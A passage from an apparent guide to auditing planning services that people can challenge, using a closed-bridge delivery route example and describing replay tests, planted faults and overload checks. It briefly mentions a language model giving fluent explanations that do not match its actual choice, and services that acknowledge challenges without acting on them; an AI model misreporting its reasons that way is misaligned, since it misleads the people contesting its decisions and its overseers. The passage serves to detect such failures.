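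The third check is to replay a settled challenge. The auditor restores the facts, arguments, priorities and software version from the time of the decision and runs the case again. In the bridge case, the replay should accept the argument from the photograph and produce the highway route. The auditor then removes the photograph, which should bring back the bridge route. If the planner still chooses the highway, something other than the photograph decided the case, and the record does not show what. If a language model generated the arguments, the replay should use the stored ones instead of requesting new ones.

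The auditor should choose the cases, including some in which the service rejected the challenge. A later plan that could use the same bridge is also worth running. If the bridge is still closed but the planner chooses it again, the service corrected one delivery but left the error in its data.

### Signs of failure

If one type of question has never changed a plan, the plans may have been good, or that type of question may be unable to change them. An auditor can find out which by planting faults in plans and checking whether challenges get them corrected. In the four-question dialogue of Mahesar and Parsons, a false fact in the initial state would never be corrected, however many people asked about it. When a type of fault goes uncorrected, the auditor should ask the challengers whether they noticed it. Those who noticed the fault but found no way to object need a new type of question, and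 those who did not notice it need more information.

Suggested questions can help people who do not know where to start, but they also influence what people ask. Fouilhé and colleagues added suggestions to the final version of their program after a pilot in which lay users often struggled to formulate questions. Participants took 61.7% of their questions from these suggestions. They asked one type of question far more than any other, possibly because the program often suggested it. If a service never suggests asking about the age of the road data, few people may challenge the data, and the service's operators could wrongly conclude that the data are good.

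Too much information can have the same effect as too little. Baier and colleagues note that explanations take effort to process and that a long list of valid reasons may confuse people. Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation of Kim's refusal, 23 said more information could make it harder to understand. To test for overload, a buyer can plant the same fault in plans with 2, 20 and 200 steps. If challengers usually find it in the 2-step plan but rarely in the 200-step plan, the display is probably the cause. Filtering may help, but the buyer should check that it does not hide the planted fault.

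Explanations can also be fluent but wrong. One of the seminar groups observed that people may give convincing reasons that do not match their choice, and a language model can do the same. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions and found that their model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not measure whether its summarised answers were correct. An auditor can compare each stated reason with the record. In the test, the auditor can also replace a true reason with an invented one, such as a weight limit on the highway, and count how many challengers notice. If challengers rate the true and altered explanations as equally helpful, their ratings do not measure accuracy.

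Finally, a service may answer challenges politely and promptly without acting on them, so the plans stay the same or people keep reporting the same closed bridge. Surveys may not reveal this, because the option to appeal can by itself make a procedure seem fairer. The auditor should compare the accepted challenges with the versions of each plan. Every accepted challenge should have led to a new version or to a recorded reason for keeping the old one, for instance that the van was already taking the highway.
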